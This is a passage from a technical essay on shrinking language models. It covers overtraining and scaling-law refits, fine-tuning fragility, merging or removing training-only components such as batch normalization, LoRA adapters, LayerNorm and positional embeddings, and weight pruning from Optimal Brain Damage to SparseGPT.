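Nearly all the runs behind the original formula used at most about 100 tokens per parameter, and overtraining goes well past that. Sardana and colleagues therefore trained 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, to see whether small models keep improving. They did, up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, but only the 150-million-parameter model was trained that far. The 2.5-billion model stopped at 500 tokens per parameter, and the 6-billion model had a single run at 20.

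When the researchers fitted the formula only to their runs of up to 100 tokens per parameter, it also overestimated how much further tokens would improve the model. No version of the formula fitted the longest runs of the smallest model well.

The constants are uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a chart and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, and rounding β for publication made the fit worse. The published constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refit gives about 20, in line with the two other methods Hoffmann's team used. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fitted 217 of the smaller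 runs and got β = 0.459.

These differences greatly affect the choice of size. The table gives, for four sets of constants, the number of training tokens a 2.5-billion-parameter model would need to match a 5-billion-parameter model trained on 362 billion tokens.

| Constants from | Training tokens needed | Pays off after serving |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.9 trillion | 0.6 trillion |
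| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.9 trillion | 3.4 trillion |
| Sardana and colleagues, all 47 runs | 2.1 trillion | 4.1 trillion |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 10.5 trillion | 29 trillion |

The last row extrapolates a formula fitted to runs below 10²¹ FLOP to a run more than 150 times larger, so it is better read as a warning than as an estimate. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula predicts the loss of larger runs poorly, and does worse as the gap in compute grows.

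Under the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, overtraining still saves compute overall, but the best size is larger. The model that reaches the same loss with the least training compute has about 8.8 billion parameters and trains on about 180 billion tokens. The 5-billion-parameter model is already overtrained by comparison, and it uses less total compute after serving about 190 billion tokens. A developer about to spend heavily would do well to train a few small models first at the intended ratio of tokens to parameters and fit the constants to those.

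### When the model gets several tries

The calculation so far assumes that the model answers each question once. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) considers systems that generate k answers to the same question. It sets separate limits on training compute (6ND) and inference compute (2Nk per token position), and looks for the N, D and k that give the best results. Under a fixed inference limit, a model half the size can generate twice as many answers.

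A model that has probability p of answering a question correctly on each try has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of getting it right at least once in k tries. A model with a 5 per cent chance per try reaches 75 per cent in 27 tries, while a stronger model with a 20 per cent chance per try reaches 36 per cent in two. Real gains from retrying are smaller because questions differ in difficulty, and more tries hardly help on questions the model almost never gets right.

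Roberts and colleagues made their predictions in two ways. The first adds the term G/k^γ, which shrinks as k grows, to the Chinchilla formula. The second predicts accuracy directly and accounts for variation in difficulty. Both favour models that are much smaller and trained for longer than the Chinchilla rule suggests.

They tested this on eight tasks with 106 models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. At equal training compute and equal inference compute, the best overtrained model beat the best compute-optimal one on every task. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, an overtrained model with 37 million parameters succeeded 49.9 per cent of the time, compared with 27.3 per cent for a compute-optimal model with 455 million. The training compute works out at about 3,100 tokens per parameter for the small model and 21 for the large one. The inference compute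 allowed about 27 tries for the small model and two for the large one.

The other wins are less impressive, because both models scored below 2 per cent on three of the four public tasks. All the models had fewer than 1 billion parameters, far fewer than most services use, so the result may not hold at those larger sizes.

A bigger problem is that a question counted as solved if any of the tries was right. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) points out that generating several answers and keeping the best requires a way to select among them. A programmer can run tests on 27 versions of a program, but no such test exists for 27 guesses at the last word of a passage. Picking the most common guess helps only if the model produces the right word more often than any particular wrong one. The case for a tiny overtrained model is therefore strongest where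 answers are easy to check.

### Fine-tuning an overtrained model

Developers seldom deploy a model straight after this main stage of training, called pretraining. They usually fine-tune it first, by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) object in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that overtraining can spoil this step.

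"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" compares copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the copies with more pretraining were always better. After fine-tuning on instructions, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was up to 3 per cent worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent worse on general tests. It performed about as well as a copy pretrained on 1.5 trillion.

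Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more fragile. They added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of models with 15 to 90 million parameters, and the damage grew with the number of pretraining tokens. Past some point, the damage exceeded the gain from the extra tokens. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. A lower learning rate reduced the damage, but sometimes the model then learned the new task less well.

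Springer and colleagues did not see the problem in 7-billion-parameter models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the larger models may not have trained long enough to show it.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute much of the damage from fine-tuning to the learning rate used in pretraining. Developers normally lower it towards the end, which leaves the model in a state where small changes to its weights raise the loss sharply. SmolLM3-3B kept a constant rate for most of its pretraining, and the damage from fine-tuning jumped just when the rate began to fall. The paper recommends fine-tuning with the lowest learning rate that still achieves the desired performance on the new task. Developers could also shorten the final decay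 or drop it.

The evidence is correlational and comes mostly from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Token count may matter as well. In the small-scale experiments by Springer and colleagues, every model finished with a learning rate of zero, and those with more tokens were still more fragile. (Longer runs also spend more steps at low rates, so this doesn't settle the matter.)

Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned their own models on three of the tasks. The best number of tokens per parameter fell somewhat, as the objection would suggest, but stayed well above the Chinchilla recommendation, and the overtrained models still did better in every comparison. On SciQ, a set of science questions, an overtrained model with 84 million parameters scored 66.8 per cent, while a compute-optimal one with 347 million scored 57.6 per cent. But the researchers tested each model only on the task they had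 tuned it for, so the results provide little evidence about lost general ability. The objection also matters for overtraining a model and then pruning it, because pruning changes the weights too, but Springer's team left that question for future work.

### The ratios developers choose

Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio has grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* for LLaMA-65B, from Roberts and colleagues for Llama 2 and Gemma 2, from the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) for Index, from *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) for SmolLM2, and from Meta for Llama 3.

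| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 1.5 trillion | 22 |
| Llama 3 405B | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 290 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 trillion | 890 |
| Index-1.9B | 2.8 trillion | 1,470 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 2 trillion | 14,800 |

Meta gave the smallest and largest Llama 3 models about the same amount of text, so their ratios differ almost fiftyfold.

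For mixture-of-experts models, the ratio of training tokens to parameters depends on which parameters one counts. The *synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026) lists DBRX, a model from Databricks, with 12 trillion training tokens and 132 billion parameters, of which 36 billion are used for each token. That is 91 training tokens per parameter when counting all parameters, or 333 when counting only those used for each token.

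The lifetime calculation assumes an unlimited supply of fresh text, but some developers don't have enough to overtrain. *SozKZ* (2026) describes a Kazakh model with 600 million parameters that was trained on about 9 billion tokens, or 15 per parameter, because little Kazakh text was available.

### Wrong forecasts and slow memory

A developer has to choose N and D before anyone has used the model, and the forecast of S may be badly wrong. With the published constants, training the 2.5-billion model rather than the 5-billion one uses about 20 per cent more lifetime compute if the model serves only 100 billion tokens. If it serves 10 trillion, the 5-billion model uses 74 per cent more than the smaller one.

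A developer who overestimates use wastes at most the extra training compute, while one who underestimates it wastes more compute with every token served. A developer who guessed too low can still make a smaller replacement later, such as by distillation. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, so guessing too low may be the more likely mistake. Expected use also depends partly on the size chosen, since a smaller model answers faster and may attract more use.

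Counting FLOPs also understates the advantage of a small model when memory limits the speed of serving. Sardana and colleagues repeated their calculation in dollars, using rental prices for A100 chips and 8-bit weights for serving. They assumed that chips reach 50 per cent of their peak speed when training and processing prompts, but only 1 per cent when generating text.

| Compute-optimal model | Tokens served | Model with the least lifetime compute | Model with the lowest lifetime cost |
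|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion on 276 billion tokens | 200 billion | 5.4 billion on 367 billion (saves 2.6%) | 2.9 billion on 929 billion (saves 34%) |
| 13 billion on 577 billion | 1 trillion | 8.3 billion on 967 billion (8.5%) | 4.3 billion on 3.1 trillion (49%) |
| 30 billion on 1.56 trillion | 5 trillion | 16.4 billion on 3.27 trillion (16%) | 8.6 billion on 12.1 trillion (58%) |
| 70 billion on 4.26 trillion | 10 trillion | 41.6 billion on 7.92 trillion (12%) | 21.5 billion on 27 trillion (54%) |

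A busy service that batches requests well would exceed 1 per cent, and its best size would lie between the last two columns. The largest savings also depend on ratios above 1,000 tokens per parameter, where the formula is probably too optimistic.

On a phone or laptop, the available memory may determine the model's size. The developer then picks a model that fits and trains it on as much text as the budget and supply allow, regardless of the compute-optimal ratio.

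## Taking out the parts that serve only training

Once a developer has chosen a target size, the safest parts to remove are those that were useful only during training. The developer can merge some of them into neighbouring weights without changing the output. Others are separate from the main network and can be removed entirely. A few are part of the main computation, and the network needs further training before it can work without them.

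### Folding batch normalization

Batch normalization keeps the numbers inside many image-recognition networks on a steady scale. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced the step and used it to bring an image classifier to its previous accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps. For each output of a layer, batch normalization subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. During training, the mean and deviation come from the current batch of examples. At inference, they are fixed averages collected during training, so the calculation reduces to one multiplication and one addition, which can be merged into the weights of the preceding layer.

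Suppose the weight is 0.5, the mean 3, the deviation 4, the scale 2 and the shift 1. An input of 10 is multiplied by the weight to give 5, normalized to 0.5, and then scaled and shifted to 2. The merged weight is 2 × 0.5/4 = 0.25, and the merged bias, a constant added to the result, is 1 − 2 × 3/4 = −0.5. The merged version also gives 0.25 × 10 − 0.5 = 2, and the two versions agree for every other input.

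Language models mostly use layer normalization (LayerNorm) or a variant of it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that LayerNorm can't become a linear step in the same way. It computes a new mean and standard deviation for each token from that token's list of numbers. If every number in the list doubles, so does the standard deviation, and the output stays the same, whereas multiplying by a matrix would double it.

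Subtracting the mean in layer normalization is linear, though, so it can be merged into the preceding layers. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) adjusts those layers' weights so that their outputs always average zero, and adds one centring step after the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that first represent the tokens). Only the division remains, and removing it takes further training.

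### Parallel branches and adapters

RepVGG, an image-recognition design from Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2021), adds whole branches for training and merges them afterward. Its layers are convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights across the image. During training, each layer sums the outputs of a 3 × 3 convolution, a 1 × 1 convolution and, where the input and output have the same shape, a branch that passes the input through unchanged. Each branch has its own batch normalization.

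To merge the three branches, an engineer folds the normalization into each one and writes each as a 3 × 3 grid of weights. The 1 × 1 convolution becomes a grid with its weight in the centre and zeros around it, and so does the branch that passes the input through. The engineer then adds the three grids together. If the centre weights for some channel are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9, the merged centre weight is 1.6, and the other eight weights are those of the 3 × 3 branch.

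In one of the smaller RepVGG networks, training with extra branches raised accuracy on ImageNet from 72.4 to 75.1 per cent. Merging the branches after training raised the speed from 1,061 images a second to 1,810. The merged network has the same architecture as the one trained without branches, so the accuracy gain came entirely from training. Both networks made the same number of passes through the data, but the one with branches did more computation in each pass, so training the plain network for longer might have closed some of the gap.

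Ding and colleagues also tried putting a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, at the end of each branch. Accuracy rose further, to 75.7 per cent, but the branches could no longer be merged because a ReLU is non-linear. For example, multiplying by 3 and then by 2 is the same as multiplying by 6. With a ReLU between the two steps, an input of 1 still gives 6, but an input of −1 gives 0, so no single multiplier works for both. Likewise, when there is a non-linear step between two matrices, no single matrix gives the right answer for every input.

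Low-rank adapters, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), merge just as easily. Fine-tuning then freezes each chosen weight matrix P and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to P. The layer computes (P + BA)x, and after training P + BA replaces P. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, B and A together hold 131,072 weights, compared with 16.8 million in P. Here the extra parameters reduce the resources needed for training and aren't meant to help the network learn better. A company that serves many fine-tuned versions of one model may prefer to leave the adapters unmerged, so that all the versions can share P.

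### Large temporary matrices

The temporary part can also be much bigger than the matrix it merges into. *Train Overcomplete, Deploy Compact* (Oh, Lee and Ryu, 2026) uses such parts to repair a language model after consecutive layers have been removed. Its method, OverRep, trains the two layers after the gap. They receive the input that used to go to the first removed layer, and training brings their output close to what the original model produced at the same depth.

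A layer has seven large weight matrices, four in attention and three in the part that processes each token separately. OverRep surrounds a matrix P with two others: W, which has the same shape as P, and D, which is square and acts on the output. The procedure is:

1. Set W to zero and D to the identity, so that D(P + W)x equals Px and the layer starts out unchanged.
2. Put a non-linear function σ between D and the rest, blended with a plain pass-through: ασ(z) + (1 − α)z, where z = (P + W)x. Raise α from 0 to 1 over the first 1 per cent of training.
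3. Lower α smoothly, so that it reaches 0 when 80 per cent of training is done.
4. Train for the remaining 20 per cent with α at 0, so that the weights settle while everything is linear.
5. Replace P with the single matrix D(P + W).

The best version adds W and D to only some of the matrices, but on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model it still trains 650 million parameters. The same repair without the extra matrices trains 101 million. The merged model contains none of the additional 550 million.

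The extra matrices rescale the gradient G in the same way as Arora's factored matrices. With M standing for P + W, the merged matrix moves during the linear phase in the direction

−(DDᵀ)G − G(MᵀM)

instead of −G. At the starting values this is −G − GPᵀP. The first term is the ordinary step, and the second adds to it most in the input directions to which the pretrained matrix already responds strongly. This derivation assumes very small steps of plain gradient descent with P frozen. The experiments used a version of Adam, and in one of the two layers P trained as well, so the formula is at best a partial explanation of the results.

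Oh and colleagues compared OverRep with LoRA and three other repair methods on identically pruned models. The table gives each pruned model's average accuracy on ten tests of reasoning and knowledge, as a percentage of the original model's accuracy.

| Model | 25% pruned: best other method | 25% pruned: OverRep | 50% pruned: best other method | 50% pruned: OverRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 88.7 | 92.6 | 71.5 | 76.9 |
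| Llama 2 13B | 94.6 | 95.3 | 78.7 | 85.5 |
| Llama 3 3B | 84.7 | 90.2 | 63.9 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 87.1 | 91.3 | 63.0 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 74.1 | 75.3 | 57.4 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.2 | 80.6 | 57.9 | 63.1 |

The largest gains, both on the 3-billion-parameter model, are 5.5 points at 25 per cent pruning and 8.4 points at 50 per cent, or 3.2 and 4.9 points in raw accuracy. The percentages also make all the methods look better than they are, because most of the tests are multiple-choice and guessing alone can produce a good part of the score. The 8-billion-parameter Llama, pruned by half and repaired with OverRep, scored 23.3 per cent on MMLU, where guessing among the four options would give 25.

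Losses are larger on tests that require the model to write an answer. On these, the 3-billion-parameter model kept 47.1 per cent of its original performance with a quarter of its layers removed, and 10.7 per cent with half removed.

Some of OverRep's advantage comes from its extra training time. On the 3-billion-parameter model at 25 per cent pruning, training the same layers without W and D retained 86.9 per cent of reasoning performance after 1.8 hours. With W and D the figure was 89.0 per cent, and with the temporary non-linear function 90.2 per cent, after 5.5 hours. A fairer comparison is with Streamline, an earlier method that trains 101 million parameters and has no temporary matrices. Oh and colleagues ran Streamline for 100 passes through the data and OverRep for 20. With stored intermediate results, each took 4.6 hours. Streamline retained 86.1 per cent. Streamline has its own way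 of selecting which layers to remove, so the match isn't exact, but the result suggests that longer training alone would not have closed the gap.

Ordinary fine-tuning of all the remaining layers did better than OverRep at writing answers. With half the layers removed, it retained 19.2 per cent on those tests, compared with OverRep's 10.7 per cent. OverRep did better, at 26.7 per cent, only when Oh and colleagues trained it to match the original model's final output probabilities instead of its intermediate results.

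### Heads and companion networks

Some training-only components produce an output that nobody needs afterwards. Removing them requires no algebra and leaves the main network's output as it was.

DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts language model from 2024, was trained with an extra module. The main model predicts the next token, and the module predicts the one after that. The module combines the main model's last internal result with the actual next token and passes them through one more transformer layer. Training adds the module's loss to the main model's, with a weight of 0.3 at first and 0.1 later. The main model therefore learns from two predictions at each position in the text, which may lead it to compute information that helps predict tokens beyond the next one.

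The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) tests this on two smaller models, discarding the module before measuring. The model with 15.7 billion parameters solved 26.8 per cent of programming problems on the first try when trained with the module and 20.7 per cent when trained without it. For the model with 228.7 billion parameters, the figures were 53.7 and 44.5 per cent. Other results were mixed. The larger model's MMLU score fell slightly, from 67.5 to 66.6, and neither model got much better or worse at predicting ordinary text. Each model was trained on the same number of tokens with and without the module, so training with it took somewhat more compute.

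A developer can also keep the module to speed up generation. The module predicts the second token ahead, and the main model checks that prediction while producing the next token. Generation speed is usually limited by fetching weights from memory, so checking an extra token adds little time. DeepSeek reports that 85 to 90 per cent of the predictions were right and that generation ran 1.8 times as fast. Keeping the module adds about 14 billion parameters to the main model's 671 billion in the deployed system.

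In self-supervised image learning, which uses unlabelled photographs, the part discarded after training is called the projection head. It is a small network between the main network and the loss. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) made two distorted copies of each photograph by cropping and recolouring it. They trained the main network and the head together to give matching outputs for the two copies and different outputs for other photographs. They then discarded the head and used the main network's output to classify images.

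Training with a non-linear head gave about 3 percentage points more accuracy than training with a linear one, and over 10 points more than training with no head. Discarding the head after training still worked better, because the layer before it gave over 10 points more accuracy than the layer after it. The training loss favours ignoring whatever the distortions change, and that information seems to be lost in the head rather than before it. When Chen and colleagues tried to predict which of four rotations had been applied to an image, they were right 67.6 per cent of the time using the layer before the head and 25.6 per cent using the layer after it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

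Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does, often also trains a value network to predict the reward the model is likely to get. Training then uses the difference between the actual reward and the prediction. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a correct answer counts as +0.1 on an easy question with a predicted reward of 0.9, but as +0.9 on a hard one with a predicted reward of 0.1. Subtracting the prediction makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. The deployed model doesn't need the value network, although game-playing programs such as AlphaGo keep one to evaluate positions as they search.

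For language models, the value network is often as large as the model itself, and it may not be necessary. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced it with the average reward of a group of answers to the same question. In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argued for bringing it back. Starting from the same 32-billion-parameter model, their method scored 60 on a mathematics competition, compared with 50 for a leading method without a value network, though the two methods also differed in other ways. When they skipped training the value network in advance, the score fell to 11, so a poorly trained value network can be worse than none.

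### Removing LayerNorm

LayerNorm is harder to remove because every later layer depends on its output. Baroni and colleagues removed it from all four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model family from 2019. They replaced each token's standard deviation with a fixed number, the average standard deviation across the tokens in a batch. The remaining operation is linear, so it can be merged into the next weights.

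Replacing every LayerNorm at once damaged the model irreparably, so the researchers removed them one at a time and let the model adjust to each removal. For GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, they started with ordinary fine-tuning for 50 steps of about 516,000 tokens each. They then removed the normalization before each layer's feed-forward part, which processes tokens separately, at one layer every four steps. Next they removed the normalization for attention's queries and keys, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. After that, they removed the normalization for the values, which carry the information itself, at one layer every six steps. Finally, they removed the last LayerNorm, just before the output, at step 722. The released model comes from step 800.

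An extra term in the loss penalised differences in standard deviation between tokens, so that one fixed number would work for all of them. An early version without this term worked on the smallest GPT-2 model but not on the larger ones.

Without LayerNorm, GPT-2 XL ended with a loss of 2.505 on held-out web text, compared with 2.480 for a copy that kept LayerNorm and had the same amount of fine-tuning. The difference of 0.025 makes the actual next token about 2.5 per cent less probable on average. In GPT-2 Small the difference was 0.067. Further fine-tuning didn't narrow these gaps, so LayerNorm seems to slightly improve the finished model as well as helping it train.

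*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) reports a smaller penalty, 0.0087, for removing all 25 LayerNorms from a modified model the size of GPT-2 Small. The removal took 5,000 further training steps, which may account for some of the apparent success.

*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) gradually replaces normalization with a fixed rescaling during training. Each normalization step becomes a blend of the two operations, and a single setting shifts all the steps together from normalization to rescaling. In models of 1 to 30 million parameters trained on simple children's stories, the final loss was 0.7 to 1.5 per cent higher than with ordinary normalization. These models kept the last normalization before the output.

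Kanavalau and colleagues show why the last normalization is different. The model turns its final scores into probabilities, and if the right token already has the highest score, multiplying all the scores by the same number above 1 makes the loss smaller. If the right token scores 2 and the only other candidate scores 1, the right token gets a probability of 0.73. Doubling both scores raises that to 0.88, though the model has learned nothing new about the text. The last normalization cancels any overall change of scale in its input, so training can't lower the loss this way. Without it, the scores kept growing until the researchers added a penalty for straying from a fixed scale.

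All this removes very few parameters. GPT-2 XL has 97 LayerNorms, each with 1,600 scales and 1,600 shifts, or 0.02 per cent of its weights in total. It also saves very little arithmetic, although skipping the separate steps can save some time. In a text-generation test by Kanavalau and colleagues, throughput rose by up to 18 per cent after the remaining rescalings had been merged into the weights. Baroni's team and Somani removed LayerNorm to make the models easier to analyse.

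### Removing positional embeddings

Attention alone doesn't account for the distance between tokens. Most language models add this information with rotary positional embeddings, which rotate each token's query and key by angles proportional to the token's position. The match between a query and a key then depends on how far apart their tokens are. The angles come from a fixed formula, so rotary embeddings have no learned parameters, and removing them removes a step from the computation but doesn't make the model smaller.

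A model can in principle work without positional embeddings. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and previous work had proved that the first attention layer can compute positions from this restriction alone. But Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) found in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* that models trained without the embeddings did worse throughout training, and traced this to the models' gradients.

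When a text consists of one repeated token and the model has no positional embeddings, all the keys are identical, so each token attends equally to itself and every token before it. The values are also identical, so averaging them gives the same result at every position, and the same thing happens in the next layer. Changing the query or key weights would not change the output, so their gradients are exactly zero. With rotary embeddings, the rotations make the keys differ, and the gradients can be nonzero.

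At the start of training, the embeddings of all tokens are small random numbers and therefore close together, so real text is close to the case of one repeated token. Gelberg and colleagues prove that in a model without positional embeddings, if the token embeddings differ by at most a small amount ε, then any preference for particular positions and the gradient that would strengthen it are both at most a constant times ε in every layer. Useful attention patterns, such as attending to the previous token, therefore start to form slowly. The theorem covers only the beginning of training, when the model has not yet learned to tell positions apart, so it doesn't show whether a trained model still needs positional embeddings.

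To find out, they trained a model of about 500 million parameters for 16,000 steps of about a million tokens each and dropped the embeddings at different points. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| Steps with positional embeddings | Steps without | Final perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | none | 21.72 |
| 14,000 | 2,000 | 21.73 |
| 8,000 | 8,000 | 22.42 |
| none | 16,000 | 23.77 |

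The model that had its embeddings removed after 14,000 steps matched the one that kept them and clearly beat the one that never had them. The total number of steps was the same, so the removal added no training compute. However, the final 2,000 steps used a higher learning rate than the original run to make up for their small number.

Dropping the embeddings made the models better at handling texts longer than their training texts. The slowest rotations don't complete a full turn within the training length, so longer texts produce angles that didn't occur in training. The usual remedies slow these rotations further, which distorts attention between distant tokens. Gelberg and colleagues tested SmolLM, a 360-million-parameter model, on finding a seven-digit number hidden in a text twice its normal length. It succeeded 74.9 per cent of the time without positional embeddings, and 48.3 per cent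 with the best of the usual remedies they compared.

SmolLM had already trained on 600 billion tokens, and it regained over 95 per cent of its original performance after less than 5 billion more. Its average on six standard tests eventually rose from 53.1 to 53.4, and that of a 1.7-billion-parameter version rose from 60.3 to 60.6. Llama 2 7B, the largest model the researchers tried, averaged 26.1 on three long-text tests after 20 billion tokens of further training, compared with 20.0 originally and 21.9 with the best alternative. In the longer retraining of SmolLM, large gradients sometimes made training unstable, so the researchers had to add a step that normalises queries and keys.

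*Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes the same removal in a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters. The developers dropped the embeddings before the last stage of training, when the learning rate falls, because they thought the model could still adapt easily at that point. The loss rose by about 0.12 and recovered quickly.

### Checking a merge and spotting failures

An engineer can easily check an exact merge by running the same inputs through the network before and after merging and comparing the outputs, which should differ only by rounding. The comparison should use at least 32-bit numbers, because the common 16-bit format bfloat16 can round a single number by up to 0.4 per cent, enough to hide a small mistake or to look like one.

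If the outputs differ by more than rounding error, the cause is often a step that wasn't in its final form. During the comparison, batch normalization has to use its stored averages, not the test batch's. In OverRep, α has to be exactly zero, since merging at 0.01 would silently discard the remaining non-linear part. Folding batch normalization into the convolution after it can also cause errors at the edges of the image. The normalization doesn't shift the zeros that the convolution adds as padding, but the merged bias includes that shift everywhere.

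When a removal isn't exact, average loss on familiar text can fail to reveal serious damage. GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm looked fine on web text like that used for its fine-tuning. But on The Pile, a more varied collection, Baroni and colleagues measured a mean loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original model. The median rose only from 1.01 to 1.09. Three of 10,000 samples caused the high mean. They contained characters such as tabs and page breaks in combinations missing from the fine-tuning text, and the loss on single tokens reached 5 million. The original model probably avoided this problem because normalization kept its final scores within bounds.

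The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average prediction entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible tokens, fell from 2.86 to 2.53 with no gain in accuracy. A few units in the original model adjust its confidence through the last LayerNorm, and without LayerNorm they had no effect.

Other failures occur during removal. The loss normally jumps after each LayerNorm is removed and then settles, but in some runs the gradients grew from step to step, or exploded in a single step, and the model never recovered. This happened most often when Baroni's team removed the normalization of attention's values. The larger models needed much expensive tuning before the procedure worked.

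## Pruning weights, channels and experts

After the training-only parts are removed, all the remaining weights take part in the computation, and nothing marks the ones the network could do without. Pruning methods estimate the damage from removing each weight, for all the weights at once. Testing each weight separately, by setting it to zero and measuring the loss, would take 8 billion tests for a model with 8 billion parameters, and the results still wouldn't show which weights could be removed together.

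### Half the curvature times the squared weight

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), started from the general formula for how the loss E responds when the weights u change by small amounts δu:

δE = Σ gᵢδuᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢδuᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼδuᵢδuⱼ + smaller terms

Here gᵢ is the gradient for weight i, and hᵢᵢ is the curvature, or how quickly that gradient changes as the weight moves. The third sum runs over pairs of different weights, and hᵢⱼ measures how moving one changes the gradient of the other. Together the h's form a square table called the Hessian.

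Three assumptions remove most of the formula. After training has converged, every gradient is close to zero, so the first sum disappears. The third disappears if deleting several weights does as much damage as deleting each of them alone, added up. The smaller terms don't matter if the loss is close to quadratic. Deleting weight k changes it by −uₖ, which leaves

damage ≈ ½ hₖₖuₖ²

A weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 0.4 scores 0.05, while a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 20 scores 0.1, so the smaller weight is more important. Computing all the curvatures takes about as much work as computing the gradients.

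Le Cun and colleagues tested the formula on a network of 2,578 parameters that read handwritten digits. The predicted rise in loss matched the real one until they had deleted about 800 parameters, or 30 per cent, after which the terms the formula neglects grew too large. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500, or 60 per cent, and performance hardly changed. Guided by the scores, they also removed an entire layer from an earlier, larger digit network, which held half its parameters. The squared error on test images rose by 50 per cent, yet the network misclassified fewer of them.

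### Correcting the weights that stay

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992), objected to the assumption that deletions don't interact. In every problem they examined, the Hessian had large entries for pairs of weights. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the full Hessian H. It forces weight q to zero and finds the changes to all the other weights that keep the damage smallest:

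δw = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) × (column q of H⁻¹)

damage = ½ w_q² / [H⁻¹]_qq

If the entries for pairs are all zero, the second line reduces to the older formula and the other weights do not change.

Suppose two weights, 1 and 2, act on inputs that carry nearly the same information, so the Hessian of the loss has diagonal entries of 1 and off-diagonal entries of 0.9. Under a quadratic approximation, deleting the first weight and leaving the second unchanged raises the loss by 0.5. Optimal Brain Surgeon also raises the second weight from 2 to 2.9, which reduces the increase in loss to 0.095.

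Hassibi and Stork compared the methods on a nine-weight network that computes exclusive-or (whether exactly one of two inputs is on). Deleting the smallest weight, or the one that Optimal Brain Damage picked, left a network that could not solve the problem even after retraining. Optimal Brain Surgeon picked a different weight from either of these, and its corrections kept the error at zero. On three small logic problems, it cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 without losing accuracy.

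But the Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights. For a model of 8 billion parameters, that is 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store.

### One layer at a time

*SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) avoids this problem by giving each layer its own target, which is to keep the layer's output on a sample of text (the calibration data) close to what it was before pruning. If X holds the layer's inputs, W its original weights and Ŵ its pruned weights, the error is ‖WX − ŴX‖². This error is exactly quadratic in Ŵ, so Hassibi and Stork's formulas apply without approximation. All the layer's outputs share the same Hessian, which is XXᵀ up to a constant factor and has 16.8 million entries for a layer with 4,096 inputs.

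The sharing breaks down once different outputs lose different weights, because each output would then need its own inverse. SparseGPT restores it by going through the inputs in a fixed order:

1. Run the calibration text through the model, record the layer's inputs, and compute XXᵀ and its inverse.
2. Take the first 128 columns of the weight matrix and mark the weights there with the lowest w²/[H⁻¹].
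3. Go through those columns from left to right. Delete the marked weights, and correct only the weights further right in the same row.
4. Repeat for the next 128 columns, using the corrected weights.

Because corrections only change weights to the right, every row can use the same sequence of inverses, and computing the whole sequence takes about as much computation as one extra inversion. However, when a weight near the right-hand edge is pruned, few weights remain to compensate for it.

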